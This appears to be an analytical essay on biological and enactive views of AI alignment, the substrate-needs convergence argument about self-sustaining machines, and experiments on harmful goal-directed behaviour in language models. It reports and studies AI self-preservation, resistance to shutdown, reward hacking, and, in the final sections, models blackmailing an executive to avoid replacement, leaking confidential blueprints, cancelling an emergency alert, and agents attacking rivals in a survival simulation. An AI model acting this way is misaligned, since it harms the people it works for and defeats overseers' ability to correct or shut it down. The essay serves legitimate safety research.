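Di Paolo says the missing property is adaptivity. An adaptive system monitors whether it is heading toward the limits of what it can survive, and turns back before it reaches them. If the cell starts pumping out salt when the level climbs from 8 to 9, it treats a rising level differently from a falling one. With adaptivity, conditions can be better or worse for the cell while it is still alive.

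A machine can do something similar, as when the cooling system in a server room speeds up its fans before the chips overheat. Froese and Ziemke therefore require an agent to produce itself as well as regulate itself. They discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but only the experimenter would have a reason to care. The cell's salt limit follows from the chemistry that keeps the cell in existence, not from anyone's choice.

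This explains how an organism could have standards of its own, but the step from precarious existence to meaning is open to doubt. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the step isn't logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. *Living systems*, a critique of this branch of enactivism, objects that the way organisms and their surroundings affect each other doesn't justify talk of purposes.

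### What an enactive machine would need

Froese and Ziemke turn the two requirements into design principles. First, a machine must generate its own identity, as an organism does by staying alive. Second, it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. They leave open whether only metabolism could meet the first requirement, but they consider a fully metabolizing machine impractical, if not impossible, to design.

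Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI" because it seems to rule out the usual ways of building things. If engineers assemble the agent, its identity comes from them. Artificial evolution doesn't help, because a programmer has to specify the individuals that compete. Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have "no direct influence at all" on the agent, so engineers would have to design an environment in which an agent forms itself and then behaves as they hoped.

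Froese and Ziemke were trying to improve scientific models of natural minds, and the demand makes sense for that purpose. It is awkward for alignment, because a designer with no direct influence on an agent can't directly influence its goals. Froese and Ziemke also expect such an agent to be unusually robust, since it would maintain even the mechanism by which it maintains itself. That robustness would be useful in a robot exploring Mars, but it could also make a robot harder for people to stop when they needed to.

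### Cannon's two arguments

Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applies these ideas to failures like that of King Midas. An AI system that "solved" climate change by eliminating humanity would have solved the problem as stated. People don't think to rule out this solution because it is obviously irrelevant to what they want. Cannon therefore thinks the central question is how to make the things that are relevant to humans relevant to AI as well.

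Cannon thinks existing approaches try to address the problem by defining the goal better, and he includes Stuart Russell's proposal to keep machines uncertain about what people want. He grants that this uncertainty would make a machine cautious, but points out that it doesn't guarantee the machine will ever understand any better.

His alternative rests on two arguments. The first runs as follows:

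1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second argument adds that beings of similar kinds will share values, so AI would share human values if it were similar in kind to humans. Cannon calls this "ontological alignment". To be similar in this way, a machine would need a body, a place in a physical and social environment, tools that extend its reach, and a precarious existence it had to maintain.

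Even if both arguments succeed, they don't show that aligning a lifeless machine is impossible. Being like a human might lead a machine to share human values without being the only route to them. Language models have already learned a good deal about what people find relevant from human writing. Cannon doesn't claim that his route is the only one, either. He places existing methods at the "low bandwidth" end of a spectrum and his own at the "high bandwidth" end, and considers them compatible.

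Cannon also admits that similarity doesn't guarantee alignment. Humans are very similar, yet they have built nuclear weapons to use against one another. This is partly because precarious beings care about their own survival. Two people in a lifeboat with enough water for one are in conflict because they agree completely about what matters. A machine that had to keep itself going might understand hunger and danger much better than a chatbot does. It would be less likely to repeat Midas's mistake, but it could still compete with people for what it needed to survive.

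Cannon also points out that people want AI partly because it is tireless and can find solutions humans would miss, and that a machine loses some of these advantages as it becomes more like a person. At the far end of his spectrum, the machine would be another human being, built with enormous effort.

### Kiefer on desire as constrained entropy

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks what a machine would need in order to value anything, and is less interested in making machines human. Training can make a model behave as though it shared people's values, but he doubts that this gives the model anything like human motivation. He calls alignment "deep" when what motivates a system agrees with what motivates people.

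Kiefer's answer uses entropy, which measures how many possibilities are open and how evenly probability is spread among them. He argues that living things maximize entropy under constraints, and he compares life to a fire. Someone building a fire arranges the wood so that air can get in and smoke can get out, but once the fire catches, it spreads by itself. An organism's genes and knowledge are among its constraints, like the arrangement of the wood. Kiefer thinks desire comes from the activity that these constraints channel, a tendency toward change and variety found throughout physics.

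He thinks a computer running a program is more like a sign made of flaming letters. The letters carry the message, which would stay the same if the sign maker replaced the fire with light bulbs.

One of his examples of constrained entropy is empowerment, a measure that researchers use to model behavior without giving an agent a specific goal. An agent has high empowerment when it can reach many different states and control which one it reaches. The formula is:

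I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Imagine a robot between two rooms that chooses "left" half the time and "right" half the time. If it always reaches the room it chooses, an observer is unsure which room it will enter until the observer learns its choice, and is then certain:

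I(S;A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Now suppose a faulty motor sends it to a random room whatever it chooses. Knowing the choice doesn't help the observer at all:

I(S;A) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

If the motor obeys 90 percent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the robot's empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If somebody locks the robot in one room, there is no uncertainty to begin with, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

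A switched-off robot is in the same position as the locked one, because nothing it could choose makes any difference. A system that maximized its future empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. Bostrom predicts similar behavior from systems with widely differing goals, so motivation that is healthy on Kiefer's model is not obviously safe. Kiefer does say that agency isn't essentially about preserving the self no matter what, at least if "self" is meant narrowly, and that life as a whole has no stake in keeping any one form. That may be true of life as a whole, but a particular machine could still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

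### Mortal computation

A programmer could write the empowerment formula into an ordinary program, so the formula can't distinguish living agents from lifeless ones. Kiefer agrees, and says the difference is in the hardware. He thinks real agency requires a strong form of "mortal computation", Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation in which the software is lost when its hardware fails.

An ordinary digital chip treats one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0. Electrons jitter constantly, but designers make sure that the jitter doesn't affect the program unless it is large enough to cause an error, so the same program runs identically on millions of computers. Kiefer argues that small fluctuations in a brain are part of the thinking. In his view, a change in the state of an animal's neurons is itself a change in what the animal believes or wants, and he thinks its actions draw on this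 variability. Seth also doubts that anyone can separate the brain's software from its hardware, though he is mainly concerned with consciousness.

Kiefer mentions that a program could take its random numbers from physical noise instead of calculating them, and calls this a first step toward mortal computation. But if the calculated numbers have the same statistical pattern as the physical ones, robots using either kind will explore, hesitate and change direction about equally often. Even if only the robot with physical noise has begun to originate its own actions, as Kiefer could say, people near the two robots would have no reason to fear one more than the other.

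### Reward hacking as a symptom

Kiefer connects his theory to behavior when he discusses reward hacking. A cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees can avoid messy rooms or turn off its camera. People hack their rewards too, for example by taking drugs that stimulate the brain's reward system directly. But Kiefer thinks a person can have other reasons to stop, whereas a system trained purely by reinforcement has "no possible grounds for diverging" from the hack. He expects the problem to get worse as systems become more capable.

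He adds that people can change what drives them. Someone might take up meditation hoping to want different things, without being able to foresee what those will be. A program intelligent enough to rewrite its own goal would still base the decision to do so on its present goal. Kiefer thinks that only entropy maximization can explain how living agents get beyond this limit, and that it generally prevents shortsighted reward hacking.

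That explanation may fit an imaginary robot that cares only about a number in its memory, but most reward hacking has a simpler cause, which is that the measure left something out. Being alive, with a full set of human motives, doesn't always stop a salesperson from booking next month's sales early to earn this month's bonus. A better measure can also reduce reward hacking in a lifeless system. If the cleaning robot's score came from a sensor it couldn't reach, it would gain nothing by turning off its own camera.

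Kiefer acknowledges that the choice of goal matters. He thinks a "paperclip stabilizer", which keeps something near a target level, may be less threatening than a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. He then sets this aside as a digression, because the program would still govern the machine from outside. This passage is one of the more useful in the paper for someone trying to prevent harm.

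Because of the same theory, Kiefer doubts that present AI systems will spontaneously become successful "Machiavellian agents". He thinks their motivation is far less sophisticated than their knowledge. He also sees a tension between great power and sophisticated agency, which people fear in combination. Digital systems can become very powerful because they can copy what they know easily and exactly, but in his view sophisticated agency requires mortal hardware, which doesn't allow such copying.

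An example in his own paper supports some of the fear, though. He describes a powerful system trained to predict its next input, and allows that in theory it could learn to commandeer resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. If those resources included a city's power supply, the residents would lose electricity even if the system wasn't Machiavellian.

### Robots with something to lose

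Other researchers have proposed giving machines a stake in their own existence. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) note that definitions of intelligence do not specify whose goals a machine is pursuing. They say an intelligent agent should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", and they want to model robots on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's temperature, chemistry and other conditions within livable limits. They argue that in animals with minds, feelings express how well this regulation is going. A robot that monitored its own condition might have something equivalent to feelings, and might cope better in unfamiliar environments.

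Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, shows how programmers can add homeostasis to reinforcement learning. They choose some internal conditions, such as battery charge or the strain on a joint, and give each an acceptable range. The system's reward is then:

reward = task reward − λ × (cost of leaving the acceptable range)

λ sets how much the system's own condition counts. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery, and its battery charge should stay above 20 percent. Each percentage point below 20 adds 1 to a penalty, and the trip would leave the battery at 5 percent, so the penalty is 15. If λ is 0.5, the delivery is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15, or 2.5 points, and the robot makes the trip. If λ is 2, it is worth 10 − 2 × 15, or −20 points, and the robot recharges first.

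Candia-Rivera says that systems of this kind have no existential concern. By Froese and Ziemke's standard, the delivery robot is no different from the robot on the table, because a programmer chose its 20 percent limit. But it has a functional goal of keeping its battery charged, which is enough to change its behavior.

Built-in self-preservation may also be enough to make the robot harder to stop. LeCun's point was that Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no reason to protect itself after the delivery, which no longer holds if programmers have given it one. Suppose the robot loses 5 points whenever it stops working. It then has a reason to keep its owner from shutting it down after the coffee has arrived, and even when it has nothing to do. Raising λ to make the robot look after itself better strengthens that reason. Programmers could make an exception for shutdowns that the owner has authorized,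 but they would have to define "authorized" without leaving a loophole.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) makes a similar objection, that Man and Damasio's proposal would produce survival machines. Man and Damasio answer that a robot with feelings would be safe if it also had empathy. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group of ten that included Man and Damasio, developed this idea in Science Robotics. They argue that current work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize and perform emotions without feeling any, and so promotes sociopathic behavior. They think protecting people requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where Damasio works, explains that human sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but at least fear the consequences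 for themselves, while an AI system has neither pain nor fear of death to hold it back.

Fear of consequences restrains some people who lack sympathy, but only while they expect to get caught, and it gives them a motive to get rid of whoever might catch them. Human sociopaths are as vulnerable as anyone else, so vulnerability doesn't produce empathy by itself. Nearly all the safety in the proposal has to come from the empathy. If engineers built the vulnerability first, they would have roughly the sociopath they were trying to avoid, a machine that feared for itself and felt nothing for others.

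### Michael Levin on motives that nobody designed

The biologist Michael Levin, in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, thinks machines may already have motives that nobody gave them. Unlike most people who argue from biology, he doesn't think minds are limited to living things. He believes even very simple systems can have goals and abilities that are not "in" their design in any conventional sense.

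One of Levin's examples comes from sorting algorithms, the short procedures computers use to put a list in order. He and two colleagues let each item in a list move itself according to a simple rule. When they mixed items that followed two different rules, items with the same rule tended to cluster for a while, although neither rule included an instruction to do so. Another example is the Anthrobot, a tiny moving structure that his laboratory grows from human cells. The first major new ability his team found in Anthrobots was healing. Levin finds this encouraging but says nobody can guarantee that such surprises will be pleasant, especially in systems less like living ones.

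He applies the idea to language models, whose sentences may suggest an inner observer with preferences when none exists. The system as a whole might still have a quite different kind of mind that nobody has identified. In that case, developers could train a model to describe its values exactly as they want without affecting its actual motives.

The warning about talk is sensible whether or not the rest is true, because a model's description of itself is weak evidence about what it will do. The claim about hidden motives needs more support. The gathering of items in a sorted list may be a side effect of their rules. To count as a functional goal, it would have to continue despite obstacles. Researchers could test a language model for unexpected goals in the same way, by changing its circumstances and checking whether it still brings about the same result. These tests would miss a motive that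 never affected the model's behavior, but such a motive couldn't hurt anyone. Levin says his laboratory is still investigating how closely a system's own motives match the goals its designers tried to build in.

He has another objection to alignment, which doesn't depend on claims about machine minds. Human societies disagree about how to live, so he doesn't see how anyone could align AI with "human values" in general. Developers will have to choose some values and disclose them. This is a serious difficulty for any system meant to serve everybody, but less of a problem for a user who wants an agent to book a train without taking the rest of her money, because almost all societies agree that it shouldn't.

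### Would reliable behavior be enough?

Kiefer recognizes that most alignment researchers want AI to behave well and care less about whether its values are deep. He thinks this is a mistake, partly for a reason unrelated to safety. Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor, but good behavior wouldn't show whether the successors felt or valued anything. If they didn't, Kiefer writes, their rise would be "an unmitigated disaster for life".

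His other reason does concern safety. He says superficial alignment "cannot be trusted", because a system that only appears to be a coherent agent may stop behaving like one when circumstances change. Two bookkeepers might both be honest for ten years, one because she thinks stealing is wrong and the other because there is a camera above the safe. If the camera breaks, the second may start stealing. Knowing what someone values helps predict what they will do in a new situation.

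But deep alignment in Kiefer's sense provides very little of this knowledge. An employer who learned that a bookkeeping machine was deeply aligned would still not know whether to trust it with money. By Kiefer's account, even plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, because both are living agents driven by constrained entropy. He accepts this conclusion and calls it a limit of the theory. Agreement about particular goals also depends on culture, on what each party has learned, and on whether they act on a comparable scale.

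Tests of behavior give more specific information. If an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions in tests without failing, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 0.03 percent of the time. But an agent that failed at that rate and made 1,000 decisions a day would still fail about twice a week. The figure also applies only to situations like the ones in the tests, and Kiefer is worried about situations unlike them.

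People can trust something in a new situation, even if it doesn't share their values, when its workings are well understood. An elevator has a brake that grips the rails if the car starts to fall. The brake has no values, but passengers who have never been in a falling elevator can rely on it because engineers understand it well enough to predict what it will do when a cable snaps. If developers understood an AI system that well, and knew the limits of their understanding, its reliable behavior would be enough for safety whether or not it shared anyone's values. They don't yet understand large language models that well, so Kiefer's distrust of good behavior is reasonable for now. It would be just as reasonable toward a living machine whose goals had formed without its designers' direct influence.

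## Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen on why self-sustaining machines could not be kept safe

Cannon and Kiefer think a machine would have to become more like an organism before it could fully share human values. By contrast, Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer who calls Landry a mentor, argue that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if their builders had aligned them perfectly at the start. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material that makes up a machine or an organism. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

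### What "self-sustaining" assumes

Ellen defines general AI as machinery that can operate and maintain its own parts in the physical world without human help. By this definition, a company that automated its entire supply chain would count, while a brilliant program that relied on human technicians would not.

Every physical part wears out, so machinery that had to survive without people would need to make its own replacements. For computer chips alone, it would need mines, chemical plants, chip factories, assembly plants and a supply of electricity, and it would have to repair all of these. Nobody has built an automated economy of this kind, but it would have something like the organizational closure that Jaeger finds in a cell, since each part would help to produce others.

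Landry and Ellen treat such an economy as a changing population of parts, even if a single program directs it. They therefore think selection could happen inside one AI, much as it happens among a body's cells when some become cancerous.

### The argument step by step

Will Petillo set out the theory in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen checked for accuracy. Petillo did not say whether he believed it, and tried to show only that it was plausible. In shorter form, it runs like this:

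1. Machinery that makes and modifies its own parts will produce variants that it did not foresee.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or spread, so they become more common.
3. The machinery as a whole therefore shifts its surroundings toward the conditions its materials need.
4. Those conditions are deadly to organic life.
5. No control system inside the machinery can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the shift.
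6. The machinery will therefore destroy organic life, whatever goals it started with.

The first four steps are empirical claims, and the fifth is the one that Landry and Ellen say they can prove.

An invented example shows how the first three steps could work. Suppose the program that runs one chip factory happens to order a few more spare parts than it needs. That factory breaks down less often than others, so the central AI copies its program to every factory. After many rounds of such copying, the factories take up more land and use more water, although the central AI never had growth as a goal.

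In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, in which a system plans toward explicit goals and finds that resources would help. In Ellen's process, selection acts from outside on needs that no part of the system has to represent, just as small dinosaurs evolved feathers from bristles without intending to fly. A "need" is only a condition that a part requires to exist, so the theory applies even to machines that feel and value nothing.

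The evidence for the fourth step comes from chemistry. Roman Yen, summarizing Landry's work in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, writes that carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 degrees Celsius, and silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000. Manufacturing chips requires great heat and poisonous chemicals, running them efficiently requires cold, and oxygen rusts metal parts. But machines need these deadly conditions only in particular places. People work in chip factories today, close to furnaces hot enough to kill them, because the heat stays inside the furnace. To conclude that machines would end life on Earth, Landry and Ellen have to show that the deadly places would keep spreading, which depends on whether anything could stop the spread.

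### The missing proof

Petillo and Ellen agree that the claim about control is the crux, but Petillo left its proof out of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that people would first have to understand the argument's outline, which takes patience. He compared the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also used an unfamiliar method to reach an unwelcome conclusion. This comparison is a reason to read a proof carefully, but it can't replace the proof itself.

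In a later discussion of the post, Petillo reduced the dispute to a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive numbers being good. The exponent a sets how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and b sets how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. Suppose a is 2 and b is 3. An AI with a capability of 0.5 has an effect of 0.25 − 0.125, or +0.125, but at a capability of 2 the effect is 4 − 8, or −4. If the exponents are swapped, the effect at a capability of 2 is +4. Whether the effect is good or bad at capabilities above 1 therefore depends on which exponent is larger, and the formula doesn't determine that. Petillo says the control theory reasoning that is supposed to show which is larger was too complex for him to follow.

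Landry's most specific mathematical support is Rice's theorem from computer science, which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behavior has a given property. Landry infers that no AI could tell whether the code it is about to write will be safe, even approximately and in a useful length of time. But the theorem is about exact answers for all programs, with no time limit. It does not rule out a checker that approves new code only if it can show the code to be safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it need not approve any dangerous ones.

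Yen accepts that people can write checkers for certain programs, but argues that nobody could restrict an AGI to writing only those programs. But Yen defines an AGI as a machine with no limits on the decisions it makes, which already rules out such a restriction. A reader pointed out that there is no strong reason to build an AI like that.

Ellen also has an argument that doesn't rely on Rice's theorem. A control system can correct only what it measures, but selection can act on any physical effect that helps a part persist. For example, a program that has been checked and approved might still run a factory that leaks a solvent nobody thought to install a sensor for. This is a real limit on control, and more computing power would not remove it.

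But a control system can weaken selection without tracking every effect, because selection also requires inheritance. Suppose a robot arm happens to wear in a way that makes it last longer. If the factory builds every new arm from the same approved design, the new arms don't inherit that advantage. Inheritance is harder to block when the machinery adopts a change on purpose, as it does whenever it learns something and copies the result. Landry and Ellen's worry is therefore much more convincing for learned software than for worn parts.

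### Copying errors over a thousand generations

Some objections concern error correction, which engineers already use to keep digital information intact. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future and has debated the theory with Ellen, explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast the general principle that people can combine unreliable processes into a far more reliable one if the error rate is below a certain level.

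Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of machines copies a safety rule to the next. The rule is one million bits (1s and 0s) long, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each time the rule is copied. On average, one bit flips per generation, so after 1,000 generations about 1,000 bits are wrong.

Now suppose that each machine makes three copies, compares them, and keeps whichever value appears at least twice in each position. A bit now comes out wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place. The chance of this is about:

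3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12

Over a million bits and 1,000 generations, the expected number of errors is 0.003, so there is a 99.7 percent chance that the rule hasn't changed. With five copies, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 100 million. Voting helps because each copy is right much more often than it is wrong. If every bit had a 60 percent chance of flipping, voting among three copies would raise the error rate to about 65 percent.

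Random copying errors therefore don't have to build up until a machine loses its original goals. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A bug in the program that compares the copies, for example, could change all of them in the same way. If a fault like that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each generation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 generations would be about 10 percent, no matter how many copies the machine made.

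Ellen accepts that error correction works very well for individual bits, and that backups work in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. But Ellen argues that a learning machine changes its own code deliberately, so voting among copies would preserve the new version as faithfully as the old one, whether or not the change was safe. An error is also much harder to define in a whole automated economy than in a string of bits, because there is no correct copy to compare the economy with.

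One of the replies to critics uses the Boeing 737 Max as an example. Boeing and its regulator had tightened their controls after two earlier crashes, and their procedures should have prevented a door panel from coming off in flight, but one came off anyway. Small lapses on a factory floor can combine in ways that nobody checks for. This is good evidence that control is never perfect, but it doesn't show that imperfect control must end in extinction. Aircraft makers find faults and fix them, and flying remains very safe overall. Landry would answer that an AI powerful enough to reshape the planet might make a mistake that leaves nobody to fix it.

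### Can anything outweigh selection?

Natural selection doesn't always prevail. In the discussion of Petillo's post, a commenter called Dakara points out that people now have fewer children than they did in the twentieth century, although evolution favors reproduction. Another critic of the theory notes that most Hindus in India have refused for many centuries to eat the cattle around them. If people can forgo an advantage for that long, a society of intelligent machines might too.

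Ellen replied that a few thousand years is very short in evolutionary terms, and that people give up little by protecting cows because both need nearly the same surroundings. Ellen added that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because any group that kept expanding could ruin the planet by itself. That holds if the restrained machines do nothing about the others, but an AI that wanted to protect people would have strong reason to stop them, as an immune system attacks cancer cells. Petillo also uses cancer as an example. Immune systems destroy most cancerous cells but miss some, and he leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse. It might have to do much better, since a cancer that escapes kills one person and an expanding machine population could kill everyone.

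Dakara suggested that a superintelligent AI could build 100 layers of defense, with the others replacing any layer that began to fail. Landry answered that every extra layer makes the system more complex and gives it more to control. Petillo conceded more, agreeing that an AI's values and security systems would work against selection, and said that researchers should investigate how strong each force is. If the outcome depends on which force is stronger, safety isn't impossible in principle. It may still be impossible in practice, but showing that would require measuring the forces.

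Landry has estimated that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen supports this by noting that machines can copy code quickly, manufacture parts in days or months, and start with abilities already learned from humans. These are good reasons to expect machines to change faster than animals, but they aren't enough to derive the 500-year figure.

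Dakara also argued that an aligned AI clever enough to understand the danger could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself. Petillo thinks the outcome would depend on when the AI understood the danger. If it were still in a laboratory, it might only have to convince its operators not to release it. Once it had spread around the world, an attempt to shut everything down would favor whichever parts were hardest to shut down.

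### Living apart or living together

Another objection is that machines don't need the Earth, since most of the solar system is cold, dry and free of oxygen, which would suit them well. Ellen replies that expecting machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some might leave, but those that stayed would have the planet's mines and factories to themselves and would multiply.

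Landry considers a barrier that would keep machines and organic life apart on Earth. As Yen explains the argument, only the machines would be strong enough to build and maintain it, and it would have to hold forever, because a single hole could let in machines that multiply without limit. The machines would also need a reason to maintain it. Landry says people could offer them only labor, intelligence or reproduction. Machines would be better at the first two and have no use for the third, so they would get nothing in return for maintaining the barrier.

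The same argument is also an answer to people who expect symbiosis, the close partnership between species that has often evolved in nature. These partnerships usually last because both sides benefit. Ellen doesn't see what an automated economy would get from humans once it could do everything they do, which is a fair reason not to expect symbiosis to arise by itself.

But a reader of Yen's summary noticed that the argument leaves out alignment. An AI that has no use for people won't protect them for its own benefit, but someone might still build an AI whose goal is to protect them. Landry responded that two agents can stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism, meaning the way they take in and use energy and materials. He calls this a general theory of alignment convergence. He concluded that the goals of machines and organisms must drift apart because their metabolisms have very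 little in common.

An example in Yen's own summary counts against the theory. Asked whether carbon-based AI would be safer, Yen answers that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources even though the two are biologically very similar. Sharing a metabolism did not protect the chimpanzees, and may have made things worse, because similar creatures want the same land and food. Landry could reply that a shared metabolism is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. He would still have to explain why a machine with no shared needs couldn't keep a goal its designers gave it, and his explanation depends on the unproved claim about control.

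People could also make the partnership necessary by design. In Petillo's account of Dakara's position, an aligned AI might refuse to automate some of the work needed to maintain itself, so that it would always depend on humans. Petillo replies that somebody else would then build an AI without this limitation, and that AI would win. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about competition between developers. It is a reason to regulate what they build, and it implies that a safe machine is at least possible.

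### Ali Hossaini's alternative

Like Landry, Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, thinks the danger comes from machines that become lifelike, and that they wouldn't have to be intelligent. He points out that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do. He defines a biological agent as a system that captures energy from its environment and uses it to produce its own components and reproduce. He thinks that if engineers gave a machine these abilities, deliberately or by accident, it could spread like zebra mussels, which have invaded many lakes and rivers. He calls such machines "biodigital agents".

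As evidence that simple systems can be surprisingly capable, he cites a slime mold that solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light, and a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects with a very simple neural network. These examples show that useful behavior doesn't require much thought, but not that machines are close to reproducing, since nobody has made a robot that can manufacture its own replacements from raw materials.

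Where Landry and Ellen declare safety impossible, Hossaini proposes ways to prevent and detect the danger:

- Engineering standards would prohibit machines from taking energy directly from their environment.
- Energy audits of computer networks would look for consumption that nobody can explain.
- A program modeled on the search for alien radio signals would look for unusual patterns of energy and information on the internet.
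- If such an agent did appear, officials would contain it with methods adapted from epidemic control.

An advantage of these measures is that an inspector can check them without knowing a machine's goals. Some would need refining. For example, a ban on taking energy from the environment would cover a harmless solar-powered weather station but miss a self-copying program that ran on other people's computers. Audits would catch large thefts more easily than small ones. If a data center uses 100 megawatts and the auditors can account for all but 1 percent, the missing megawatt could power 1,000 servers that use a kilowatt each.

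Hossaini's standards would also do little about AI that causes harm while people supply its power, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would need to work on teaching machines ethics as well, though Hossaini presents his proposals as a shift away from it.

Landry and Ellen's argument applies only once machines can sustain themselves, and Hossaini wants standards that would stop them from reaching that point. Those standards could therefore work even if Landry and Ellen are right about what would happen afterward.

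### What the argument implies for present AI

No existing AI system can sustain itself. People design the chips, run the factories and power stations, and replace the servers that fail. Selection does act on AI models in the market, but a model that people stop maintaining can't build a new data center. So even if Landry and Ellen's argument were correct, it would not follow that today's language models can't be aligned.

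Petillo thinks the process has started in a weak form. He says a machine ecology already exists and is growing at nature's expense, though it doesn't yet threaten human survival because people can still change course. Data centers are indeed growing, but ordinary economics explains this without any selection among the machines' parts. Companies build data centers because they expect customers to pay, and a government can refuse permission for new ones.

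The theory is more useful as a warning about automation. Companies could automate mining, chip-making, construction and repair one at a time, each for sensible business reasons, and perhaps nobody would notice when the last essential human job disappeared. Keeping people in a few of those jobs would preserve a simple means of control, because machines that can't replace their own parts will eventually stop working.

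Petillo adds that a system that is safe when people first use it must stay safe as it grows and changes. Alignment researchers can accept this requirement without accepting the impossibility claim. A developer who tests a model once and then lets it keep learning for years has not met the requirement, even if people still make all the model's chips.

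## Harmful goal-directed behavior in AI systems that are not alive

Landry and Ellen's argument concerns machines that nobody has built. Boden, LeCun and Heylighen made predictions about AI that still depends on people for power and repairs. Researchers can test those predictions on language models, which have no metabolism and no animal ancestors. Since 2025, researchers have recorded models blackmailing people, sabotaging experiments and falsifying records, mostly in simulations.

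### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Alex's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared this outlook. It also learned that Kyle was having an extramarital affair.

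The researchers deliberately ruled out ethical ways to change Kyle's decision. The emails implied that employees had already failed to persuade him and that nobody who could overrule him could be reached in time. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, yet Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Qwen3-235B in 9. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed no one at first, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent.

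In a control version, the models still had sensitive personal information but faced no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. None of them blackmailed Kyle.

The researchers also tested the two motives separately. In one version, the replacement had the same priorities as Alex, and Alex had no assigned goal to protect. In a different scenario, the model learned that it would stay in service, and a company that claimed to share its goal asked the model for its employer's confidential defense blueprints. The table shows how often six of the models acted harmfully.

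| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1's results are close to what instrumental convergence predicts. It resisted replacement only when replacement would have defeated its assigned goal, and it leaked the blueprints to serve that goal even when the model itself was not threatened. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it usually resisted even replacement by a system with the same priorities. The reasoning that models wrote before acting sometimes included doubts that the new system had those priorities, and sometimes included the bare assertion that self-preservation was critical.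 Such reasoning is weak evidence of motive, since it may not reflect what produced the action.

When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent. Models often acknowledged that what they were about to do was wrong, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the remaining cases. Grok 3 Beta, for example, chose a plan it had called "risky and unethical."

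In another Anthropic scenario, which the company calls extremely contrived, Kyle was trapped in a server room under lethal conditions and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Seven of the ten models in the reported results canceled it in more than half of their runs.

### Agents that could run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a simulated world closer to an animal's. It resembles Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died if it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents these rules but didn't tell them to survive.

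In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in some models.

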